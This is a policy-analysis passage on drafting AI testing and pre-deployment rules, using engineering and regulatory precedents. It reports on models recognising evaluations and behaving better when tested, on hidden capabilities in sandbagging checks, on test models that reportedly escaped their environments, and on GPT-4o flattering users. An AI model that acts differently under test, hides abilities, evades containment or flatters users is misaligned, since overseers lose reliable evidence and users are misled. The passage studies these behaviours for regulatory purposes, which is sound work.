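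Butler and Finelli found one exception, which is that testing can establish very low failure rates for a system that receives few inputs in use but can process test inputs quickly. If a system acts once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing in their example takes only 16 days. A language model can also answer millions of test questions in a short time, so testing can establish a bound of one failure in a million for some simple functions. But someone has to judge whether each answer is a failure, and Butler and Finelli warned that this often takes longer than running the program. A chemist may need an hour to judge whether one answer would help a poisoner. Testing can't establish such a low bound for tasks that take an AI agent a whole day, because even 3,000 of them require more than eight years of computer time, although many copies of the agent can share the work.

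A rule should not set a numerical limit that nobody can test. If the tolerable failure rate is too low for any feasible test to demonstrate, the rule can instead reduce the harm from a single failure or restrict how the system is used. For example, an AI agent that may only propose changes to a power grid does not need the same proven reliability as one that makes the changes itself.

### A proposal to certify AI by failure rate

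Levy and Perl nonetheless want regulators to adopt numerical limits on AI failure rates. They argue that laws such as the EU's AI Act require safety without defining an acceptable failure rate. They propose a two-stage certificate. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs to which it applies, which for a car's automatic braking system might include glare, scratches on the lens and electrical noise. Then the developer runs a statistical test against these requirements, and the system passes if the test's upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the limit.

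The test starts with an input that the system classifies correctly, such as a picture of a pedestrian. Software makes many slightly altered copies and records the system's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer for each one. If these scores follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical adjustment, the tester can use the curve to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so during the test. The tester repeats this for many inputs, averages the results, and adds a margin for sampling error.

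The first stage improves on common practice because the authority must publicly decide how much failure to accept before the developer has any results to defend. It also sets the same target for a later retest.

The second stage has much weaker support. The main evidence is a comparison with exact calculations on networks of about 300 artificial neurons, where the estimates were off by less than 1 percent. An error of that size matters little if the limit is 5 percent, but it would be far larger than the one-in-a-billion limit in the braking example. Levy and Perl describe how a braking system would go through the procedure but report no test results for one.

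They also note that a developer can calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but they don't do so for their own example. Hoeffding's inequality, the formula they name, requires about 2 billion billion pictures to bring the sampling margin down to one in a billion with 99 percent confidence. At a thousand pictures a second, that would take over 70 million years. A less cautious formula would require far fewer pictures, but still billions.

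When researchers added random typing errors to sentences given to language models, the scores often failed to follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer applied, although in one comparison the estimates still came within 0.2 percentage points of the exact answers. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of inputs until the curve fits. The conditions covered by the certificate would then be chosen for mathematical convenience, when they should be chosen according to the hazard. The method also excludes deliberate attacks and inputs outside the agreed range, which account for much of the danger from a frontier model. A regulator could adopt the first stage now, but the second is not ready to certify such models.

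### When a failed task counts as a pass

In a capability evaluation, unlike most tests, the developer gets the reassuring result when the model fails at the task, such as designing a weapon or breaking into a network. The model may fail because it lacks the ability, but it may also fail, and so pass the evaluation, because the testers wrote poor instructions, gave it no tools or stopped too early.

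A pressure test guards against this. If the pump is too weak, the chart shows that the pressure never reached the required level, and the test doesn't count. A capability evaluation needs a similar record of effort. The rule can require testers to remove the safeguards, give the model the tools that a capable misuser would have, and report how many attempts they made. The number of attempts matters because a model that completes a task 2 percent of the time will probably fail a single attempt, but has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts.

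Testers can also check the test itself by training a model to hide an ability it is known to have, then asking a separate team to find it. If the team misses it, that team's failure to find the same ability in a new model is weak evidence that the new model lacks it.

The developers' own frameworks mostly define dangerous capability in words. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) has a "High" level for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" level for models that could open unprecedented ones. The framework requires safeguards before release at the High level, and during development as well at the Critical level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (revised in 2025) uses "critical capability levels" in a similar way. Two careful people could disagree about whether a given set of test scores meets such definitions.

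The frameworks deal with this uncertainty through safety margins. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. Anthropic took a different approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections. It had not established that the model crossed the relevant threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. Treating an unclear result as a crossing is the better default for a legal rule, because it gives the developer a reason to run informative tests.

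A legal rule should also state the margin as a number wherever possible. Suppose experts consider a model dangerous if it solves 50 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and better tools typically add 15 percentage points to a model's score before the next evaluation. The rule would then require action at 35 percent. The extra 500 psi in the preventer's pressure test serves the same purpose, although engineers understand pressure far better than anyone yet understands how scores on such tasks relate to real attacks.

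### Systems that behave differently under test

All of these criteria assume that the system behaves in the test as it would in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently. US regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and following a published pattern of speeds. According to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in September 2015, software in the cars detected this test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

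The laboratory's instruments and limits were sound, but the test was easy to recognise. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In results published in 2014, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, though both had met it in the laboratory. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested the update and found it inadequate. Volkswagen admitted the deception only in September 2015, after the regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models.

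Within days of the notice, the EPA warned carmakers that it might test any car under normal driving conditions, without telling them the details beforehand. The European Union made an on-road test compulsory for new car models from September 2017. Traffic, weather and portable instruments make road results less repeatable than laboratory ones, and the EU at first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. A test that is harder to recognise may therefore need a looser limit, and the laboratory test is worth keeping alongside it.

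Volkswagen's engineers wrote their detection software on purpose, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because evaluations often contain clues such as invented company names or an overly convenient temptation. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell test conversations from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, against 0.92 for a group of humans. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

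Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and some evidence suggests that it does. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported on training that greatly reduced covert rule-breaking in two models. The trained models also mentioned more often that they might be under test, and experiments on their written reasoning indicated that this awareness made them behave better. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use. That autumn, Anthropic found that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals of being tested somewhat increased misbehaviour in some cases. These experiments studied particular models in artificial settings, so they don't show how large the effect is in ordinary use.

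A rule can include several measures from the response to Volkswagen. It can forbid developers to train a model to detect tests or behave differently in them, as US law forbids "defeat devices" in cars. It can also require unpublished tests that change each round, provided that outside testers have enough access to run them. The closest equivalent to a road test is for testers to replay tasks from actual use, with private details removed, and check whether the model behaves as it did in the formal evaluation.

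The developer should also report how often the model appeared to recognise a test, and give the results separately for those cases. The reported rate will be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The rule therefore needs a third verdict, "inconclusive", for models that behave well mainly when they appear to recognise a test. After that verdict, the developer should have to keep the restrictions that a fail would bring until a better test gives a clear pass or fail.

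## Write the pre-deployment requirement

A pass criterion has an effect only once the law attaches a consequence to it. The pre-deployment requirement does this by naming an event, such as a sale or a public release, that cannot happen until the system has been tested. It must also specify who judges the result and whether anyone can stop the release.

### Choose the event that makes the test due

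The blowout preventer rule requires a stump test at the surface, where the crew can still make repairs easily, and another test on the seabed, where the crew can see whether the whole arrangement works.

A frontier model goes through similar stages. When training ends, a thief could copy the weights, and the developer may not have built the filters and monitors yet. Internal deployment, in which staff and AI agents use the model for real work, may follow within days. The public may not get access for months.

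The end of training is a good time for a capability evaluation, which needs only the weights and some tools. But it is a poor legal trigger, because developers keep adjusting a model after the main training run, and a company could always claim that training had not ended. The first use by anyone outside the team that trains and tests the model is easier to date, since it should appear in the company's access records.

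Public release is the easiest event to observe, and by then there is a complete system to test, but a test required only at release comes too late to catch harm that starts inside the company. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, a news report from October 2026, mentions test models that escaped their closed environments and probed outside networks. Companies also resist testing more at that stage, because they may already have announced a release date and signed up customers.

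"Release" needs a definition too. Without one, a developer could give the model to 500 corporate customers and avoid the requirement by calling it a preview. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, counts a model as deployed once any third party can use it, unless that party has access mainly to help develop or evaluate it.

The federal government's voluntary scheme is tied to an earlier event, the release of a model to "other trusted partners". An executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before that release. Suppose a developer finishes training on March 1, lets its engineers use the model from March 10, gives it to partners on May 1 and releases it to everyone on June 1. The government could start testing on April 1, which is two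 months before the public release but three weeks after the engineers started using the model.

A drafter could require two stages of testing, as for the preventer. The developer would evaluate dangerous capabilities and test security and containment before internal deployment, then test the full system before release. The developer could reuse the capability results in the second stage if the weights and tools had not changed.

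### Self-certification or approval

Car regulation shows the two basic ways to connect a test to a sale. In the US, a carmaker decides for itself whether a new model meets federal safety standards, attaches a label to each car certifying that it does, and starts selling. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve cars before sale, but it buys and tests some of them and can order a recall if they don't meet the standards. It also crashes cars with dummies inside and publishes the results (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026).

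In the European Union, a carmaker needs type approval from a national authority before it may sell cars of that type. A laboratory designated by the authority tests a representative vehicle or witnesses the maker's own tests. Once the type is approved, the company certifies that each car it builds matches it, and the authority checks that production continues to match.

Self-certification and type approval differ mainly in what happens when the evidence is doubtful. Under self-certification, the car goes on sale and the agency has to find and prove any fault, whereas type approval keeps the car off the market until the company has removed the doubt. Type approval therefore needs an authority with enough staff to examine every type of car, while a self-certification agency can pick the cars that worry it most.

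The US uses approval for exhaust emissions, so an American car goes through both systems. That gave US regulators leverage over Volkswagen, which could not sell its 2016 diesels without approval. But an approval is only as reliable as the test it is based on, and European authorities had for years approved the company's diesels using tests that did not detect their excess emissions.

Self-certification would be difficult to apply to frontier AI today because it depends on a public standard. NHTSA's standards set measurable limits, such as limits on the forces on a crash-test dummy, so the agency can prove that a maker's certification label is wrong. AI developers have no comparable limits to certify against. SB 53 instead requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law's purpose as structured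 transparency, which should produce evidence for later regulation.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues for collecting evidence before setting detailed standards. Under its proposal, companies design the safety practices and disclose the evidence, because they hold most of the expertise, and public bodies check their claims. Governments that set detailed standards too early may entrench bad ones, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The argument is good in general but less convincing for the few hazards where one failure could kill many people, because the evidence might come only from such a failure.

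The choice should also depend on how easily a developer can undo a release. A developer can take a model offline within minutes if it runs on the developer's own computers, although this doesn't undo any harm already done, but it can't take back weights it has published. This makes it easier to justify requiring approval before a developer publishes weights, even if the law lets developers certify everything else themselves.

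### What developers must already do

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026. The European Union and US states impose the binding duties, and the US federal arrangements are voluntary. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Binding? | Test or disclose? | What the developer does before release | Who can stop the release? |
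|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Test | Evaluates the model, including by simulated attack, and reduces serious risks | No approval needed; the European Commission can demand restriction or withdrawal |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | No, companies choose to sign | Both | Completes a full risk assessment, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and reports to the EU's AI Office | The developer, which promises not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable |
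| California's SB 53 | Yes | Disclose | Publishes a report on the model; large developers add their risk assessments in summary | Nobody under this law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 1, 2027 | Disclose | Much the same as in California | Nobody under this law |
| CAISI agreements | No | Test, by the government | Gives a federal testing centre access to the unreleased model | Nobody under the agreements |
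| Executive order of June 2026 | No | Test, by the government | Offers up to 30 days' access before trusted partners get the model | Nobody under the order |

Article 55 imposes the only binding testing duty in the table. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The article sets no date for the evaluation, though an explanatory recital places it "in particular" before the model first goes on the market. The article also does not set a score that the model must reach.

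The Code of Practice supplies some of the missing detail. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show compliance another way. The Code calls for lighter evaluations at trigger points during development, such as reaching a certain amount of computing or giving users wider access, and for a full assessment before release. The developer still decides how much risk is acceptable.

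A duty to disclose can indirectly create a duty to test. If a large California developer's framework promises a biological weapons evaluation before every release, the developer breaks SB 53 by skipping it. But the developer writes its own framework and may change that promise, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. According to Brookings, the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its fuller duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

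The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version follows California's law and omits the ban.

The federal testing centre in the table is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most of the proposals use the old abbreviation. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated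 earlier agreements and that the centre had no permanent basis in law.

The executive order adds a framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using classified tests. The framework would not cover a model that could help with a biological weapon but not with hacking. The order also states that this part does not authorise compulsory licences or clearance before release.

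The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework. It did not disclose the document, the measures testers would use or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret on September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because publishing them would help developers train for them. But if the procedure is also secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a model went through it.

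Six large companies also signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists commitments with deadlines, including an external auditor by December 31, 2026 and minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. None of the listed commitments requires testing before release.

### Give the reviewer a deadline

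If someone other than the developer reviews the test, the law needs to say how long they may take. The executive order's 30-day limit seems to be a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

A drafter can instead work out how long the tests take. If judging one answer takes an hour, ten chemists working eight-hour days would need more than seven weeks to judge 3,000 answers. A 30-day review has about 21 working days, enough to judge about 1,700. If all of those were harmless, the 3/n formula would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.18 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for all 3,000.

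AI agents take more work to test. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate them, told the Associated Press that evaluators have to examine every step, because a check of the final result can miss a serious mistake along the way. If an agent is asked to book a flight, for example, the evaluator has to read the full record of what it did as well as check the ticket.

The drafter can shorten the wait without shortening the review by having the review start earlier. If the reviewer gets the model at internal deployment, much of the capability evaluation can take place while the developer is still building the product. The time limit for the review should start running only when the reviewer has working access and a complete file, and it should pause while the developer owes an answer. Otherwise a slow developer could use up the reviewer's time.

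Someone will eventually miss the deadline, and the law should say what happens then. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day of the executive order, offers one answer. It proposes that the most capable models undergo a mandatory CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI has the staff and expertise to do it. CAISI would examine the model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI ran out of time because it lacked people or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

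The proposal would still improve on voluntary access. No covered developer could opt out, and the public would learn when a company had released a model against CAISI's advice. It would also keep the developer responsible for its own release decision and avoid what OpenAI calls "a single institutional gatekeeper".

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, reviews the plan provision by provision. Khan accepts that publicity before release and liability afterwards would work for most purposes. They are weakest for the worst disasters, because a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack. The deadline makes this worse, since the requirement has the least force when CAISI is busiest.

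Suppose CAISI has two teams, each able to evaluate one model in 30 days, and four developers submit models in the same week. Under OpenAI's rule, developers could release two of the four untested after 30 days. Which two would depend on their place in the queue, regardless of how dangerous they were. With a single 30-day extension, the teams could finish all four.

OpenAI would presumably reply that the duty starts only once CAISI has enough capacity. That reply depends on Congress continuing to fund the centre. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent head. Khan estimates that a House draft implies funding of roughly $100 million a year, and expects salaries for scarce experts to be a bigger constraint than computing. With automatic permission, a government could also weaken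 the requirement without repealing it, by cutting the centre's budget.

Automatic refusal has the opposite fault, because an agency that can block a product by doing nothing has little reason to hurry and never has to explain why. Khan suggests a time-limited extension, which seems the better default.

US merger law works roughly this way. Companies that plan a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If the government does nothing, they may go ahead. If it asks for more information, they generally must wait until 30 days after they have supplied it. The government gets more time only if it acts. An AI rule could allow the reviewer one extension of fixed length, with written reasons. If the reviewer still had no result by the end of it, the developer could release the model to a limited group of vetted users while the review continued.

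### Decide who can block, and on what standard

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has drafted a federal bill that would let a court halt a model. It shared the draft with members of Congress, and the news site Politico obtained a copy and published a report on October 16, 2026. A summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), stresses that the draft is early and private, and is one of several competing proposals.

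The draft would require large developers to test their models for serious risks and publish reports on new models. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each company and its models. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model. No other federal agency could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

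The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Baker Botts observes that no recently disclosed incident has caused harm on that scale. The standard could still be met, because it concerns future harm.

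"Imminent" is the harder condition, because a pre-deployment test can show that a model gives usable instructions for a biological weapon but not that anyone is about to follow them. A developer could accept the test result and still argue that no attack was imminent. A judge might answer that release to millions of people makes an attack imminent enough, but the law's central question should not depend on that argument. If the aim is to act on tests, the standard should refer to what tests can establish, such as a stated level of capability combined with safeguards that failed their own criterion.

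CNA and Baker Botts describe the draft's outside assessments as periodic, so a company might release a model between two of them. The court would then use its power mainly to withdraw models already in use. To make that power a check before release, the drafter would have to require an assessment for each release and prohibit the release until the evaluator had reported.

Khan describes the policy framework Anthropic published in June as a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail. Anthropic told Reuters that the bill represents the same proposals. As reported, however, the bill would not let the government stop a model only because it failed a test. The government would also have to show imminent danger on a very large scale. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank,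 called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

The draft would also replace state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today. OpenAI's plan would override state laws on the same frontier risks. Khan warns of a gap if Congress cancels the state laws before the federal tests exist. A drafter can avoid this gap by making the override take effect only once the federal system is operating.

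### The case for and against a power to block

Even without a testing law, the US government has already stopped access to AI models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reported that Anthropic suspended access to two of its models on June 12, 2026 because of US export controls, and restored it on July 1, the day after the government lifted the controls. The government and the company were openly disputing military uses of AI at the time. The dispute doesn't show that the suspension was unjustified, but outsiders had little to judge the decision by because no federal law set a pass criterion for the models.

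A government without a formal power to block models may therefore still halt them by whatever legal route is available. Anthropic's draft would channel such decisions through one department and a judge. Whether it would have prevented the June suspension depends on how the final text treated export controls. Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting a power that the government has used against it, just as OpenAI has an interest in an evaluator that can't block models. These interests don't make the proposals wrong, but a drafter should look hardest at the provisions that benefit the company proposing them.

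The best argument for a blocking power is that some harm cannot be repaired, especially after a developer has published the weights. Even a developer that never faces a halt would have reason to hand over a complete file and fix problems early if it needed a result before it could sell, as Volkswagen's late admission suggests.

The most immediate drawback of blocking a release is delay. A model that finds security flaws can help criminals, but it can also help a hospital repair its systems before criminals get in, and a block delays both uses. The executive order's provision for giving selected partners early access is meant to preserve the defensive use. A blocking rule could do the same by halting general release while still letting vetted defenders use the model.

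The testing agency may also be unfit to hold the power to block deployment. The Associated Press reported that officials at the US centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office and that the centre had stopped publishing its research. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Supporters of closer ties expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money, while critics fear that politics will shape its findings. An agency close to the president could use its blocking power to reward friendly companies and punish others, which is a good reason to involve a judge and to publish the grounds for every halt.

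Reviewers will pass some dangerous models and fail some safe ones. Suppose 10 of the next 200 models are too dangerous to release, and the review catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones but wrongly fails 10 percent of the safe ones. It would halt 8 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, so most halts would be mistakes. The power to halt releases would still be worth having if releasing a dangerous model did more than about 2.4 times as much harm as wrongly halting a safe one. The harm from a biological weapon would surely exceed that threshold by a wide margin. A modest financial loss may not meet it, so the list of hazards that justify a halt should be short.

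Two dangerous models would still get through, and their developers could advertise the government's clearance. The Federal Aviation Administration approved the 737 MAX in 2017, the year before the first crash. The law should therefore state that a developer that passes a review is still responsible for harm its model causes.

The standard can also vary with the length of the halt. US drug law does something similar for human trials. A company may usually start a trial 30 days after it files its plans, unless the Food and Drug Administration puts the trial on hold. The agency can do so without proving that anyone is about to be hurt, either because the risk to patients is unreasonable or because the company has supplied too little information to assess it.

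For frontier AI, the testing agency could be allowed to hold a release for up to 30 days if the model failed a stated criterion, the result was inconclusive or the file was incomplete. To extend the hold, it would have to convince a judge that the failure or the gap in the evidence concerned one of the listed hazards and that no lesser restriction would deal with it. The developer could ask the judge for an earlier hearing. In most cases, a wrong decision would then delay the release by only a few weeks, provided that the agency had the staff to use that time for testing. Without them, the agency would delay the release without gathering any new evidence for the judge.

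## Cover the time between approval and routine testing

An approval covers the version the reviewer examined. Routine in-service tests may not start for weeks or months, and some systems go into use without any valid test. A law may exempt equipment already in use when the law took effect. An installer may fit something different from the approved version, or the owner may change the system later. People may also start using a system before a sale or other event makes the test due.

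The gas pipeline that exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010 was exempt from testing, and it also differed from its own drawings.

### A pipeline that nobody had to test

At 6:11 p.m. on September 9, 2010, Line 132, a 30-inch gas pipeline, burst in a residential area. The gas caught fire, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. The operator, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), took 95 minutes to stop the flow. In *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport and pipeline accidents, traced the rupture to one of several short pieces of pipe that PG&E installed when it moved part of the line in 1956. The weld along that piece's seam was incomplete. The flaw was visible at the time, and it grew over the years until the pipe broke.

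A hydrostatic test would probably have exposed it. The operator fills the pipe with water and raises the pressure well above the normal limit, so that a weak pipe leaks water instead of gas. California began requiring the test for new pipelines in built-up areas in 1961, and the federal government followed in 1970. Both set the test pressure at 1.5 times the maximum operating pressure, which would have been 600 psi for Line 132, but both exempted existing lines. The federal exemption let an operator use the highest pressure recorded on a line between 1965 and 1970 as its permitted maximum, without further testing.

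The federal exemption entered the rule at the last stage, without public comment. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011), a letter to the federal pipeline regulator, traces it to another agency's argument that thousands of miles of pipe laid before 1952, in line with the codes of the day, could not meet the proposed rule at their current pressures. That argument did not apply to the section of Line 132 that failed, which PG&E laid in 1956. A voluntary industry standard already called for pressure tests by then, but PG&E did not follow it.

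The exemption also weakened other rules that relied on the permitted maximum. For example, safety devices could let the pressure rise up to 10 percent above it. On a line with a maximum of 400 psi, the pressure could reach 440 psi, which might be more than the pipe had ever held.

### How PG&E avoided a later inspection

Federal rules did contain a retest trigger for flaws left over from manufacture or construction. An operator could treat these flaws as stable and leave them uninspected as long as the pressure did not exceed its highest level in the previous five years. If it did, the operator had to prioritize the section for assessment, and the relevant engineering code called for a pressure test.

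In 2003 and again in 2008, PG&E raised the pressure to 400 psi at the Milpitas Terminal, where Line 132 begins. Each increase set a new five-year high, so the company could later run the line at up to 400 psi without setting off the trigger. A PG&E director acknowledged at an NTSB hearing that this practice let the company keep treating such flaws as stable. PG&E continued to check only for external corrosion and avoided seam inspections that it might otherwise have had to do. A federal official testified that the rule was never meant to be used to avoid an assessment. The NTSB's finding of probable cause included PG&E's failure to find and remove the defective pipe, but not the two pressure increases.

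Under the rule, a past high pressure effectively counted as a test. Surviving 400 psi doesn't show that a pipe can withstand more, and a flaw in it may still be growing. The NTSB cites studies from 2004 and 2007 in which such flaws are considered stable only after a test at no less than 1.25 times the maximum operating pressure, which would be 500 psi for this line.

Where the pressure was measured also mattered. On the day of the accident, electrical work at the terminal caused the pressure to rise. According to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2012), it reached 386 psi near the break, which was within the permitted maximum but higher than it had been in that section for seven years. So the 2008 increase at the terminal, some 39 miles away, had apparently not raised the pressure at the weak section to that level.

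### Put an end date on every exemption

Some exemption for existing equipment may be unavoidable, because owners cannot test everything at once. The law firm Van Ness Feldman noted in 2011 that 61 percent of US onshore gas transmission lines dated from before 1970. But the regulator did not know how many relied on the exemption. A drafter should therefore require owners to register exempt equipment, and should set a testing deadline for each group, starting with the most dangerous.

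Until equipment is tested, its owner can run it below a level it has recently withstood. If a pipe has recently held 400 psi, running it at 320 psi means it has already held 1.25 times its operating pressure. This is weaker evidence than a proper test, but it is better than running at the old maximum. In 2011, California ordered operators to test or replace many of their exempt lines. A 2019 federal rule gave operators until 2035, 25 years after the explosion, to confirm the safe pressure of many older lines. Cutting the pressure is one of the accepted methods.

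The EU's AI Act also treats existing products differently, but only for a limited time. Developers who put general-purpose models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to bring them into compliance. Age is a poor reason to exempt an AI model for long, because testing it doesn't require digging up a street, and an old model can become more dangerous as people find better prompts and tools for it. The law could forbid developers to connect an older model to new tools until it has completed its required tests.

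### Check that the tested version is the one in use

PG&E's drawings described the pipe in Line 132 as seamless, according to an earlier NTSB letter, but the piece that failed had a welded seam. An engineer who relied on those records would have assessed the line as the wrong type of pipe.

An AI developer can check this kind of match more easily, by comparing hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The developer can record the hash of the weights it tested and compare it with the hash of the weights on its servers. It can do the same for the filters, standing instructions and list of tools.

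The check has to cover every service through which customers use the model. Suppose a developer tests its own chat service, then lets a cloud company offer the same model without one of the filters. The cloud company's customers will be using a system that nobody tested, even though the weights match. The mandate should require the developer to record the full configuration with each test result and compare it with what is running at release and after every update.

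### Approve some changes in advance

Requiring new approval for every change would discourage repairs. But if the developer alone could decide which changes need approval, it could avoid the requirement by calling a change minor. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a third method for medical devices that contain AI, the predetermined change control plan. The company submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both. The company can later make the changes listed in the plan without applying again. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, and the current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The December 2024 edition explains the method in detail.

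The company first describes each change and the reason for it, how often it expects to update the device, whether software will make the change automatically, and whether every device will get it. The FDA recommends that the company propose a small number of specific changes that it can test. These may include retraining to improve accuracy, accepting images from another make of scanner, or improving results for a group of patients the device already covers. The device must keep its intended use.

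Next, the company sets out how it will make and test each change. This protocol covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests and their pass criteria, and how the update reaches users. The company must keep the test data separate from the training data. It compares the changed device with both the original and the latest version, because small losses could add up if it compared only with the latest. If each update were allowed to lose one percentage point of accuracy, ten updates could each pass and together take a device from 95 to 85 percent.

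The last part of the plan is an impact assessment, in which the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how the changes affect one another, and considers their combined effect.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company makes a listed change, runs the tests, and releases the update if the device passes. If the device fails and the company can't resolve the failure, the company records the result and does not release the change. It may repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, stresses that companies must carry out updates exactly as specified. The guidance is not binding, but selling a device that departs from its authorised plan can break the law.

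The FDA's invented examples show where the limits lie:

| Device | Change allowed under the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for intensive care patients | Retraining cuts false alarms without too great a loss of sensitivity | The retrained model can also predict a crisis in advance, and the company wants to advertise this |
| Software that examines skin lesions | It works on two more smartphones that meet the camera specification | It uses a heat-sensing camera, or patients use it themselves |
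| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining improves results for one group of patients | The company makes the same change but judges the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

The ventilator example is the most useful for a drafter because it shows that a company can't pick an easier test after seeing how a change turned out. The plan listed the change, but the company could not follow the agreed test method, so it needed a new application.

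There is little experience to show how well these plans work. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that most makers of AI-enabled devices were not using them, based on research covering 2023 to 2025. A mandate that offers such plans still needs a default rule for developers without a plan. The rule could require them to retest every safety function that could be affected by a change to the weights, instructions, tools, safeguards or user access.

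### An update that passed its tests

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

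OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the update before release, with automated evaluations, safety checks, hands-on sessions with experts and a trial with a small number of users. The automated results generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the new version. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. Some of the experts felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

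A retest trigger alone would not have prevented the mistake, because OpenAI did retest, but with tests that had poor coverage. The company also had a warning that didn't fit any of its measurements, and chose to rely on the measurements. A rule could require companies to treat such a warning as an inconclusive result and hold the update until someone has investigated. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems of this kind even when test results look good, but the commitment is voluntary.

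The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs up. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. The FDA's plans address this risk by requiring companies to assess changes both individually and in combination.

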